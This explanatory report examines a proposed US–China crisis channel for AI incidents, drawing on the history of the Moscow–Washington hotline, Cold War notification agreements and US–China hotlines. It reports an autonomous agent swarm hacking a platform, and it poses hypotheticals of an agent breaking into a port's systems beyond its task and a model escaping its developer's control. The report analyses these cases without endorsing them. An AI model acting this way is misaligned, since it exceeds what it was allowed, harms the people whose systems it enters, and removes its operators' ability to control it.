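# US–China crisis communication and incident notification for AI

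## What crisis channels do and what counts as an AI incident

In September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to open a communication channel for incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI) and to hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin on the visit from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, covered the channel in one sentence. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly which incidents would trigger its use or who would answer.

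Rival governments have kept emergency lines open since the Cold War. A *crisis channel* is a standing arrangement that lets two governments reach each other quickly in an emergency, and a *hotline* is a crisis channel with dedicated equipment or numbers and named people at both ends. Officials use crisis channels to warn the other side about an accident, ask about an unusual radar reading, or explain that military activity is only an exercise. An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system's development, use or failure causes or nearly causes serious harm.

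### Four arrangements behind the word "hotline"

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that some people likened the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The comparison fits a leaders' line, which connects two heads of government for messages that only they can send with authority, such as that a strike was a mistake or that one side will hold its forces back if the other does the same. Operators and translators keep the equipment ready, so a message can cross in minutes, but the reply depends on when the other leader chooses to answer. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, states that nobody in Beijing answered calls on the leaders' hotline after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after the mid-air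 collision near Hainan in 2001. It adds that existing lines lack people with the expertise to describe an AI failure or judge how much it matters.

Defence ministries run military lines, which officers use to ask about forces, such as whose drone they have spotted or why a ship has turned. The US–China line, the 2008 Defense Telephone Link, is secure but slow. Elmgren and Koh report that a call requires 48 hours' notice, which would be enough for announcing an exercise but useless for dealing with an aircraft already in the air.

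In incident notification, one state promises to tell another about a defined kind of event, within a stated time and with stated contents. The promise includes a test, the *notification threshold*, for whether an event qualifies. Washington and Moscow have exchanged such notices around the clock through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which they agreed to open in 1987. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) traces the centers to an earlier proposal for a voluntary exchange of information about actions that the other side could misinterpret. A State Department official directs the American center, with an active-duty senior officer as deputy. A duty officer can send a form without a conversation, so nobody first has to decide whether relations are good enough for a phone call. However, the form covers only what its drafters foresaw. Manoj Harjani, a researcher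 in Singapore, told Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that an AI version could serve as a confidence-building measure, meaning a step short of arms control that reduces misunderstanding. He said the question was whether the two governments would use it effectively.

A regular dialogue is the slowest of the four because its members meet on a schedule, and it is not strictly a crisis channel. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* models its proposal on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers hold periodic talks about safety at sea. The AI version would include technical officials and representatives of industry and cybersecurity. It would first write shared definitions, and would also set up notification procedures, exchange routine information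 and review incidents afterwards. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* endorses a similar aim, "a shared understanding of risk". A duty officer cannot apply a threshold that nobody has defined, so the dialogue has to do some of its work before the faster channels can be useful. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, bureaucratic capacity may be a more immediate constraint than mistrust, because so many agencies with overlapping mandates work on AI.

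*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a slide deck from a May 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction for dealings between AI companies and governments. In the slides, information sharing means a continuous exchange for learning and prevention, while incident reporting means a formal notice to a designated authority about a qualifying event.

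The September agreement includes a regular dialogue. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The AI incident channel could be a telephone number, a duty to notify or a mix of the two. Before the summit, the US proposed a "notification system" for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026).

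### Why rivals misread events, and what AI adds

Suppose a power company's control room goes dark and its engineers find an intruder in the network. The government's first task is *attribution*, which means working out who or what caused the event and whether anyone meant it. Investigators may be able to use logs to trace the intrusion to a server, and then to a company or country, but logs don't show what that country's officials intended. Governments therefore judge intent partly by what they already believe about the rival. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Tsinghua CISS) warns that major powers, which already distrust each other deeply, could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation.

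A denial does little to help, because a guilty government would issue the same one. Details that a sceptical official's own staff can check might be more persuasive, but secrecy makes them hard to share. A government may have to reveal how its system works or where it is weak to explain what the system did, and may have to reveal a sensor or a source to explain how it noticed the other side's system. Companies hold much of the evidence about AI and also have secrets to protect. Asia Society lists access, verification and relative advantage among the concerns that can disrupt any US–China talks on AI safety.

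Time pressure makes this worse. An official who waits for proof may lose the chance to cut off a network or move aircraft out of reach, so assuming the worst can seem prudent. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at the Tsinghua center, told Lim and Kok that designated contacts, agreed ways of classifying incidents and emergency procedures would help to clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. He is probably right, since a channel can let the suspected government respond before the other one acts, even though it cannot supply evidence that nobody has.

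When a country's missile crew or hacking team acts, officials elsewhere reasonably suppose that somebody ordered it. They rely on this inference more than any other, and AI weakens it, because an AI agent, a program that plans and takes its own steps toward a goal, may act without orders. Lim and Kok report that in July 2026 an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. *China US launch AI dialogue* cites a Chinese expert who warns that a rival could read a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. A rival could also mistake a deliberate attack for an accident, since the government that ordered it can blame a rogue agent, and every genuine accident makes that excuse easier to believe.

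The owner of an AI system that fails may understand the failure no better than the victim does. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), from an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, estimates that understanding an AI failure can take up to weeks, and recommends that every system have a containment plan for the meantime. The first honest message over a crisis channel may therefore contain no explanation, but it could still identify the system, describe what the system has done so far and list what its operators have switched off.

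Agents also act faster than crisis channels. An agent can take steps in seconds and work through the night, while a call on the Defense Telephone Link takes two days to arrange and the members of a dialogue may meet months apart. Part of this problem is older than AI, since computer worms have long moved faster than the people who wrote them. But unlike a worm, which mostly repeats its author's instructions, an agent chooses its next step based on what it finds, so it is hard to tell another government where the agent will go next.

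### Three kinds of AI incident

What one government needs to tell the other depends on what has gone wrong. For example, a Chinese coastal command might use AI to sort radar and satellite images. If the software mislabelled an American refuelling exercise as the start of an air strike, this faulty output could mislead the commander into sending mobile missile launchers out of their garrison. American satellite images would show only the launchers. Washington would need to know that they moved because of a false alarm, whether Chinese officers have recognised the error, which orders still stand and when the launchers will return. It would not need an explanation of the software. Beijing would need to hear just as quickly that the American aircraft are on an exercise.

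An incident of this kind may well fall outside an AI incident channel. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado exclude military use near the start of their eight-part test. Elmgren and Koh would put the channel in civilian agencies because they think political disputes may disrupt military contacts more easily. Godek and Elmgren would adapt existing defence channels to military AI, which would get messages to the right people but leave the channels exposed to the same disputes.

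In another kind of case, an AI agent enters another country's systems without being told to. For example, an American freight company might ask an agent to find out why its containers are stuck at a Chinese port. The agent might then guess a password, get into the port's scheduling system and start moving the company's ships up the queue. The port's security staff would see an intruder with American IP addresses changing the order of ships in a harbour that the Chinese navy also uses. Beijing would need to know who runs the agent, what task they gave it, which systems it entered, whether it has stopped, and which addresses and passwords to block if it has not.

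Elmgren and Koh would keep attribution off the channel and send clearly hostile acts by states elsewhere. This is a sensible way to keep arguments off the line, but the port's defenders cannot tell where their case belongs until they know whether the intrusion was hostile, which is what they would be calling to ask. The rule can work only if the first messages stick to technical facts, as Elmgren and Koh intend, and officials argue about blame later and somewhere else.

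A developer can also lose control of a model or its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines and try to remove its safeguards. If a criminal group copied the weights of a Shanghai company's unreleased model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, Washington would need to know about it even before any attack. To help banks and utilities prepare, it would need to know what the model can do, when the weights were copied, who may have them and what attacks using the model might look like. If the model had instead escaped its developer's control and were running on rented servers abroad, Washington would urgently need to know where those servers were and how to shut them down.

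Gomez and Machado argue that stolen weights and loss of developer control should trigger an immediate alert, before anyone has confirmed harm. There is little time to intervene, and the developer who first notices the problem is unlikely to see the damage downstream. This makes sense for containment, but it would be difficult between rivals, because the useful facts are the ones a government would most like to hide, and the recipient may be a suspect. Lim and Kok report that on September 8, 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to extract the output of American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. China called the accusation groundless. American officials who believe the accusation would hesitate to tell Beijing that a laboratory's weights had gone missing.

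### How official bodies define an AI incident

The most detailed official definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members include the United States but not China. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an "AI incident" as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm may be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss. An incident is "serious" if it causes a death or harm of similar gravity. An "AI disaster" is a serious incident that disrupts a society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

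These terms fit the three hypotheticals badly. The false alarm on the coast is the case most likely to start a war, but it counts only as a hazard because it has hurt nobody. The theft of weights counts as a hazard only because of what the thieves might do next, since theft is not the development, use or malfunction of an AI system. The port intrusion is an incident if it disrupts the port, but the disruption counts as serious only if it is also irreversible, and the port could restore its queue by morning. Yet a company that infringes copyright by training a model has caused an AI incident. The OECD category closest to what a crisis channel needs is the "serious AI hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

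The OECD's work has a different purpose. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps the same definitions and adds a reporting form with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, so that policymakers can compare harms across countries and learn from them. Broad definitions help them do this. But a duty officer deciding whether to wake a foreign counterpart needs a shorter list of harms and more attention to near misses.

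European law also defines incidents by harm. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", meaning incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to one of several listed harms. One of these is a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, which Gomez and Machado doubt anyone could test for under time pressure. Elmgren and Koh write that the Chinese government's 2025 emergency response plan places AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. This classification doesn't define an AI security incident, but it suggests that Chinese officials already regard such events as emergencies for the state to manage.

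For a US–China channel, Elmgren and Koh unofficially define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and demands an urgent, large-scale response. The theft of model weights could meet this definition before any harm occurs, but the port intrusion probably would not unless it spread. The definition excludes slow problems such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. Tsinghua CISS suggests organising the dialogue around a wider set of risks from the *International AI Safety Report*: misuse by nonstate actors, malfunction and systemic risks. Misuse and malfunction can produce an event that one government could report to another. Systemic risks often build up without such an event, so they suit a regular dialogue better than an alert.

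Washington and Beijing have published no definition of their own for an AI incident. As of November 17, 2026, their AI talks were still due that month and the alert thresholds were still unclear, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) had reported. The two sides' accounts of the September agreement even use different names for the technology. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Berkowitz reports, while Xinhua wrote "AI" throughout.

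## The Moscow–Washington hotline and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a letter from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to President John F. Kennedy took about half a day to arrive. Soviet officials delivered it to the American embassy in Moscow, whose staff had to translate it and cable it to Washington in pieces. The Soviet embassy in Washington was no faster, and its ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled in his memoirs that a Western Union messenger took away its coded telegrams by bicycle. *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon, 2020) recounts that on October 27 Khrushchev had his reply read out on Radio Moscow rather than wait for diplomatic channels.

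Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear bargaining, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, proposed a Moscow–Washington line to American officials in 1958, according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017). Both countries' leaders liked the idea, but negotiations stalled until the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962. Steven Miller (2020), a scholar of nuclear security, argues that poor communication made the crisis harder to manage and more likely to escalate.

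### A written line for emergencies

American and Soviet negotiators signed the short, mostly technical hotline agreement in Geneva on June 20, 1963. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, a reprint of the State Department's history, lists two terminals with teletype machines, a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each government promised to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government.

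The agreement reserved the line for emergencies but did not define the term. An American working paper of December 1962 had argued that listing the situations in advance was neither necessary nor desirable, and gave only an example, a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation. The agreement did not require either leader to report anything or to answer a message, and it left them to judge when to use the line.

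The Moscow–Washington hotline, popularly remembered as a "red telephone", was a teleprinter link. The negotiators preferred text because a phone call between frightened leaders could produce outbursts, clumsy phrases and bad translations, and a written message gave the recipient time to think. The Americans wrote in English and the Soviets in Russian, so each side translated the messages it received and did not have to trust the other's interpreters. The two governments exchanged teleprinters so that each terminal could print both alphabets, and they encrypted the traffic with key tapes that each supplied to the other. Military staff ran the American terminal, and civilians ran the Soviet one.

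Operators tested the line every hour, taking turns to send passages from literature or reference books. The Americans avoided anything that Moscow might take for a hint. The tests meant that somebody would notice a fault within the hour, and that the operators at both ends had handled thousands of messages before an important one arrived.

### The 1967 war

According to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*, the line carried only test messages and New Year greetings for almost four years. On June 5, 1967, Israel attacked Egypt, a Soviet ally, and Premier Alexei Kosygin sent President Lyndon Johnson the first substantive message. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* counts 20 messages by the time the fighting stopped on June 10. Nineteen were between the leaders, and the other was a retransmitted telegram from Secretary of State Dean Rusk.

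The start was awkward. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had to have the line extended to the White House. The Soviets kept asking whether Johnson was at the machine. American operators asked their Moscow counterparts how to address Kosygin, and as a result addressed Johnson's reply to "Comrade Kosygin". Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, recounts this in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Dobrynin told him that the Soviets had wondered whether the president was making fun of them.

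The equipment worked well. According to the notes to *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967), Johnson approved that first reply at 8:47 a.m., operators sent it at 8:57, and Moscow received it at 8:59.

Kosygin's purpose is less clear. His opening message called for an end to the fighting and asked Johnson to restrain Israel, but it proposed nothing specific and, as Simon and Simon point out in their 2017 article, contained nothing that couldn't have waited a few hours. It mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. Simon and Simon suspect that the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's ruling committee, had the text ready before the war and used it to gain time. In their 2020 article, they treat the message as a sincere move towards cooperation, because Kosygin had dropped the threats of his May letter and wrote of the duty of "all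 great powers". The text fits both readings, since a brief, formal message reveals little about its sender's intentions, even to specialists fifty years later.

On June 6 Johnson urged Kosygin to support a UN resolution that combined a ceasefire with a withdrawal of forces. Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply, and in the meantime the Soviet ambassador at the UN, Nikolai Fedorenko, accepted a ceasefire without a withdrawal. Thompson recalled that Washington would probably have agreed to the withdrawal too. At one point a Soviet deputy foreign minister called New York on an open telephone line to say that new instructions were coming. Although Moscow could reach the White House in minutes over the hotline, it could not instruct its own negotiator in time to secure a withdrawal for its allies.

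Johnson also used the line on June 6 to complain about Soviet press reports that American forces had joined the war. In a second *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, he wrote that it "does not help to charge the United States as a participant in aggression". American diplomats had already made the same complaint, with little effect. This time Moscow questioned the crews of its ships in the Mediterranean, who had seen no American planes in the fighting, and the charge disappeared from the Soviet media. This is one of the few cases in which the record links a hotline message to a change in the other side's behavior. But Kosygin never told Johnson about the inquiry, so American diplomats kept rebutting an accusation that Moscow had privately dropped.

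The hotline's clearest success came two days later, when Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and the Sixth Fleet sent planes towards it. Soviet observers could easily have taken the planes for the start of an American intervention. Johnson told Kosygin what had happened and that the planes were going only to investigate. Kosygin passed the assurance to Egypt and told Johnson he had. Thompson said the message had made "a big impression on the Russians". According to the transcript in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*, Rusk told senators the next day that the administration had used the line for the purpose "for which it was invented".

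The *Liberty* message was easy to believe because Johnson described an event that Soviet ships could observe, did so before Moscow had to guess what was happening, and asked for nothing in return. Nobody can show that Moscow would have reacted badly without the message, but sending it avoided that risk.

A harder exchange came on June 10, when Israel was advancing into Syria despite a ceasefire. Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union would take any necessary steps, "including military", unless the advance stopped within hours. Thompson checked the Russian text himself to make sure it included the word "military".

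Timings in the U.S. State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* show that even in the most dangerous hours of the war, Johnson took longer to approve each reply than the hotline took to transmit the message he was answering. Each of Kosygin's three messages that morning took between three and eight minutes to transmit, and Johnson had a translation between nine and 13 minutes after that. He then took 25 minutes to approve his first reply, 45 for the second and 11 for the third.

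Johnson's advisers worried that a reply that was too polite would look like backing down. He sent a calm one anyway, telling Kosygin that Washington was pressing Israel to stop, and later asked him to use his influence with Syria, where the United States no longer had an embassy. But he also ordered the Sixth Fleet to turn towards the fighting. According to Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*, CIA director Richard Helms recalled pointing out in the meeting that Soviet submarines would report the turn to Moscow immediately. The State Department's history credits the hotline with preventing misunderstanding of American fleet movements during the war. That is true of the movements after the attack on the *Liberty*, but on June 10 the Americans wanted Moscow to see the fleet move and draw its own conclusions.

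The fighting stopped by midday Washington time. Simon and Simon give most of the credit to Johnson's restraint, which seems right, although pressure on Israel also mattered and Israel had by then taken the ground it wanted. The fleet's turn probably came too late to affect Soviet thinking. The hotline sped up both Kosygin's ultimatum and Johnson's restrained response. A Soviet intelligence officer had been told to sound out an American official over lunch about how Washington would respond to an intervention, but the crisis was nearly over by the time they met. If the exchange of messages had gone badly that morning, Moscow would have had to decide without his report.

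### The 1973 war and Afghanistan

By October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, ordinary diplomatic channels were faster than the hotline. President Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet general secretary, exchanged 30 messages that month, only eight of them over the hotline.

Moscow and Washington exchanged five of these messages on October 23, after Israel had continued fighting through a ceasefire the superpowers had just negotiated. Brezhnev wrote, "Why this treachery was allowed by Israel is more obvious to you", but added that he still expected Nixon to enforce the deal. In a quick reply, Nixon accepted responsibility for Israel's conduct, said he had demanded an immediate halt, and agreed to a second UN resolution despite reservations about its wording. His reply was a real concession, though Washington also had its own reasons to keep Israel from destroying the surrounded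 Egyptian Third Army.

The most dangerous exchange began on October 24, when Brezhnev proposed through regular channels that the two countries send a joint peacekeeping force, and said that the Soviet Union might otherwise send its own. Washington took this as a threat and raised the alert level of its forces to DEFCON 3, well above the normal peacetime state. Brezhnev later wrote that the alert surprised him. Neither side used the hotline to explain the proposal or warn about the alert.

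Brezhnev used the hotline again late on October 26 to ask Nixon to honour his promises. Nixon replied twice within hours, reporting in his second message that Israel had let a supply convoy through to the Egyptian army.

Simon and Simon use the two wars to argue that the hotline was valuable mainly as a signal of cooperation, rather than for its speed. When one leader uses it to show that he wants to cooperate, the other can act as if he trusted him, at least until the crisis ends. This would explain why leaders kept using a line that was slower than the alternatives, and why Johnson's complaint about the Soviet press worked on the hotline after failing elsewhere. The evidence is thin, however, because they had few Soviet documents and, as they acknowledge, chose two crises that ended well. Brezhnev's message of October 24 would be the best test of their theory, but he didn't send it over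 the hotline.

Miller (2024) is more cautious. He notes that a dishonest leader could use a hotline to spread false information, that haste can itself be dangerous, and that the line helps only if each side believes the other wants to resolve the crisis.

President Jimmy Carter used the hotline so broadly that its intended purpose meant rather little. In *Emotion norm violations in small communities*, Simon and Simon count ten messages, and perhaps 12, between him and Brezhnev from 1977 to 1980. Carter's first was about arms control talks, at a time when there was no crisis. The Soviets found this shocking, replied through the embassy and privately asked him not to do it again. An exchange about Lebanon in 1978 was cordial, but later ones about Vietnam and Cuba were increasingly sour.

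The worst exchange came after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. In his message, which Alpha History reprints, Carter called the invasion "a clear threat to the peace" and a violation of principles that Brezhnev had signed in 1972. He demanded a prompt withdrawal and said that US–Soviet relations would suffer worldwide without one. According to UPI (1979), Carter sent the message on a Friday and the White House received the answer early on Saturday.

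The Politburo approved that answer, and its text survives in the Wilson Center's *Excerpt from the Minutes of the CC CPSU Politburo Meeting* (1979). Brezhnev wrote that the Afghan government had asked for the troops and that the matter was "exclusively the business of the USSR and Afghanistan". He complained about Carter's "immoderate tone" and said Washington should help to stop armed incursions into Afghanistan from outside. In the margin of his copy, Carter noted that the leaders who had "requested" the troops had been assassinated. He then called the reply false on television.

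The exchange changed nothing, and probably couldn't have, because Carter had read the troop movements correctly and Brezhnev had ordered them deliberately. The line had worked over the *Liberty* because one leader knew a fact that the other needed. Over Afghanistan, both leaders knew the facts, and Brezhnev was lying about them. In December 1980, a month after losing the election, Carter sent a final warning about a possible Soviet intervention in Poland, and Brezhnev didn't answer.

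The two governments agreed in 1971 to add satellite circuits to the hotline, and these began working in 1978. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* added fax machines in 1984 so that leaders could send maps and charts.

### From leaders' messages to routine notices

On September 30, 1971, the day they agreed to the satellite circuits, the two governments also signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. The hotline agreement had let a leader speak in an emergency. The new one obliged a government to speak, and said when. Over the next 17 years, three more agreements extended the practice. They created the following duties:

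| Agreement | What requires a notice | Deadline | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971, nuclear accidents | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained event that could involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war | Immediately | Mainly the hotline |
| 1971, nuclear accidents | Unidentified objects on missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create a risk of nuclear war | Immediately | Mainly the hotline |
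| 1971, nuclear accidents | A planned missile launch that will leave national territory in the other side's direction | In advance, with no fixed period | The centers, after they opened in 1988 |
| 1972, incidents at sea | Planned activity on the high seas that endangers ships or aircraft | Usually three to five days ahead | Radio warnings to mariners, and later the centers as well |
| 1972, incidents at sea | A collision or other incident between the two navies | None fixed | Naval attachés |
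| 1988, missile launches | Any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile | At least 24 hours ahead | The centers |

The accidents agreement is hard for officials to apply. If a Soviet early-warning radar showed objects that its crew couldn't identify, officials would have to decide whether the objects could create a risk of nuclear war and, if so, admit to a rival that they couldn't identify them. The agreement also requires the owner of a stray nuclear weapon to try to disarm or destroy it.

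The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement grew out of a decade in which American and Soviet ships shadowed, crowded and occasionally hit one another. In May 1967, an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships twice in two days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations, use agreed signals and stop simulating attacks. After an incident, the navies exchanged information through their attachés, and their officers met every year to review complaints. This kept most disputes between naval officers, who had a shared interest in keeping their crews safe. The agreement later became a model for American and Chinese talks on safety at sea.

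The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on September 15, 1987, to set up the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and opened them the following spring. The centers added almost no new duties. They took over the launch notices from the 1971 agreement and the advance warnings from the 1972 agreement, and handled them with a permanent staff, a standard form and a dedicated link. The hotline remained reserved for leaders. The agreement that created the centers also allows either side to send other messages voluntarily, as a gesture of goodwill, and this clause mattered in 2024.

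The launch agreement followed on May 31, 1988. A government that plans to fire an intercontinental or submarine-launched missile must send the planned date, launch area and area of impact at least 24 hours ahead. This applies whatever the missile's direction and however dangerous the government thinks the launch is, so deciding whether to notify requires no judgement. The notice remains valid for four days, which allows for delays caused by bad weather or broken parts.

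Launch notices became routine in large part because the sender controls the event and knows about it long in advance. The notice reveals little that the other side's satellites wouldn't show anyway, and the other side can use them to check it the next day. The sender also doesn't have to admit fault. None of these advantages applies to accidents, which is a caveat to citing the centers as a precedent for reporting them.

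### A lost notice in 1995 and a voluntary one in 2024

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The rocket was larger than earlier ones from the site and climbed to more than 1,400 kilometres. To Russian radar operators, it looked like a missile fired from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea, perhaps one meant to blind their radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion before a larger attack.

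The alarm went up the chain of command and activated the briefcase that connects the Russian president to his nuclear forces. Within minutes, the crews could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it came down near the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time.

Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but its notice went to the foreign ministry in Moscow, and nobody passed it to the radar crews. The 1988 agreement didn't cover the launch, because Norway wasn't a party and a research rocket wasn't a ballistic missile within its terms. Specialists still disagree about how close Russia came to ordering a strike, though not about the failure to pass on the notice. Some think Yeltsin's aides dramatised the episode, and relations with Washington were good enough that a surprise attack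 would have made no sense.

The obvious remedy was to put American and Russian officers in one room with both countries' launch data. Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement in June 2000 to build a centre for this in Moscow. Disputes over taxes and liability delayed it, then the relationship deteriorated, and the centre never opened.

The centers worked better during a much more hostile event, Russia's launch of a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro on November 21, 2024. The intermediate-range missile carried several warheads, and the Pentagon said it was based on an intercontinental design. American satellites would detect the heat of the launch within seconds, but for a few minutes their operators might not know where the missile was going or whether its warheads were nuclear.

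Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, said that Russia had sent an automatic notice through its center 30 minutes before the launch, and that it had no obligation to do so. The Pentagon confirmed that a notice had arrived shortly beforehand through nuclear risk reduction channels. Peskov was right that Russia had no obligation, assuming the missile was intermediate-range, as Russia said. The 1988 agreement covers only intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, and the treaty that had once banned intermediate-range ones ended in 2019.

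Russia warned the United States about a deliberate attack, even though it had no obligation to do so and the United States was arming Ukraine. Moscow wanted to frighten Ukraine and its supporters without making an American commander think that a nuclear war had started. The notice did not protect Dnipro, and it came only half an hour ahead, far short of the 24 hours that the 1988 agreement requires for the launches it covers. But it served the interest both nuclear powers still shared in avoiding such a mistake.

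The leaders' line was not used for this, but the duty officers were still working. The day before the strike, Peskov had told reporters that a secure video line between the two presidents existed but was not in use at the time.

### The cyber link and the 2016 election

In June 2013, Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced three links between their countries for handling cyber incidents. Their computer emergency teams would exchange technical information about malicious software coming from each other's territory. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would carry urgent questions and notices about cyber incidents of national concern. The White House cybersecurity coordinator would have a secure voice line to a deputy head of Russia's Security Council, for a crisis that couldn't be settled through the other two links.

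This division of labour was sensible, since few people can both trace malicious software and speak for a government. The weak point was the trigger, because each government decides for itself what counts as a "national concern", whereas a missile launch is visible and it is obvious who launched it. The arrangement did not oblige either side to report its own operations, and presumably neither would have signed one that did.

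In 2016 Russian intelligence officers stole emails from the Democratic Party and leaked them, and Russian hackers probed American voting systems. Obama confronted Putin at a summit in China in September. On October 7 the US government publicly accused Russia of the thefts. On October 31, eight days before the election, the administration sent a message over the cyber link. American officials told reporters that the message warned Moscow against further interference and stated that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied in cyberspace.

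Accounts of the episode often say that Obama used the "red phone", and a footnote in Simon and Simon's 2020 article says that he reportedly used the hotline. The message was a written warning rather than a conversation between presidents, and the officials who described it said it went over the link between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a separate channel built for notices.

They called Moscow's answer noncommittal. Obama said in December that he had seen no further tampering with the election process after his September talk with Putin, but the stolen emails had long been public by then, and WikiLeaks had kept publishing them until the vote. If something deterred Russia from interfering with the voting itself, it could have been the meeting, the public accusation, the October message or the threat of retaliation behind all of them. Russia may also never have planned to go further.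 At the end of December, Obama expelled 35 Russian officials.

The message resembles Carter's over Afghanistan more than Johnson's over the *Liberty*, because Washington had already decided who was responsible and wanted to threaten rather than ask questions. The link could only deliver the warning, and it did so reliably. An accident, such as a piece of American malware escaping into a Russian power grid, would have been a fairer test of the 2013 arrangement's intended use.

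### What still operates in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on February 5, 2026. It had generated more of the centers' traffic than any other agreement. The two sides had sent each other more than 25,000 notices under it, on events such as missiles moving between bases or bombers being sent for conversion. Most of this traffic had stopped well before the treaty expired. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States began withholding its own notices that June.

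The end of New START did not cancel the older agreements, because none of them depended on it. The 1971 accidents agreement, the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, the 1987 agreement on the centers and the 1988 launch agreement all remain in force. A 1989 agreement also remains in force and requires each side to give two weeks' notice of one major strategic bomber exercise a year. When Russia suspended New START, it said it would go on sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. The leaders' hotline has also stayed in operation through every downturn in relations. It has run continuously since 1963, according to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2021), though leaders now have many other ways to reach each other.

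Washington and Moscow have lost the daily exchange about forces that aren't being launched. They still have a set form and deadline for announcing a missile launch, and someone on duty to receive the notice. But a treaty no longer requires them to report that a missile has left its base for repairs, so an analyst who sees the empty launcher has to work out the reason without being told.

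## US–China hotlines and their record in crises

Washington and Beijing have a phone line between their leaders, another between their defence ministries, rules for ships and aircraft that meet at sea, and regular meetings where officers review recent close calls. They have no equivalent of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. They set up many of these arrangements after dangerous incidents showed the need for them. During later incidents, Chinese officials often did not answer the phone and sometimes cancelled the meetings.

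### The leaders' line and its first tests

President Bill Clinton announced the leaders' line in October 1997, during President Jiang Zemin's state visit to Washington. In remarks reprinted by the USC US-China Institute, he said the line would make it easier "to confer at a moment's notice". The two foreign ministers signed the agreement the following spring. According to a chronology by China's Foreign Ministry, the leaders first used the line on May 25, 1998, soon after India had tested nuclear weapons. The Christian Science Monitor's *Clinton to China* reports that they talked about South Asia for 40 minutes. This was an easy first use of the line because neither leader had to answer for his own forces' actions.

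A year later, one of them did. At 5:45 a.m. Beijing time on May 8, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They killed three Chinese journalists and injured more than 20 embassy staff. China's Foreign Ministry gives the sequence that followed:

- On the afternoon of May 8, a vice foreign minister summoned James Sasser, the American ambassador, to protest.
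- On May 9, Clinton sent Jiang a letter of apology and condolence.
- On May 10, Beijing postponed high-level military contacts and talks on arms control, suspended the dialogue on human rights, and demanded a public apology and an investigation.
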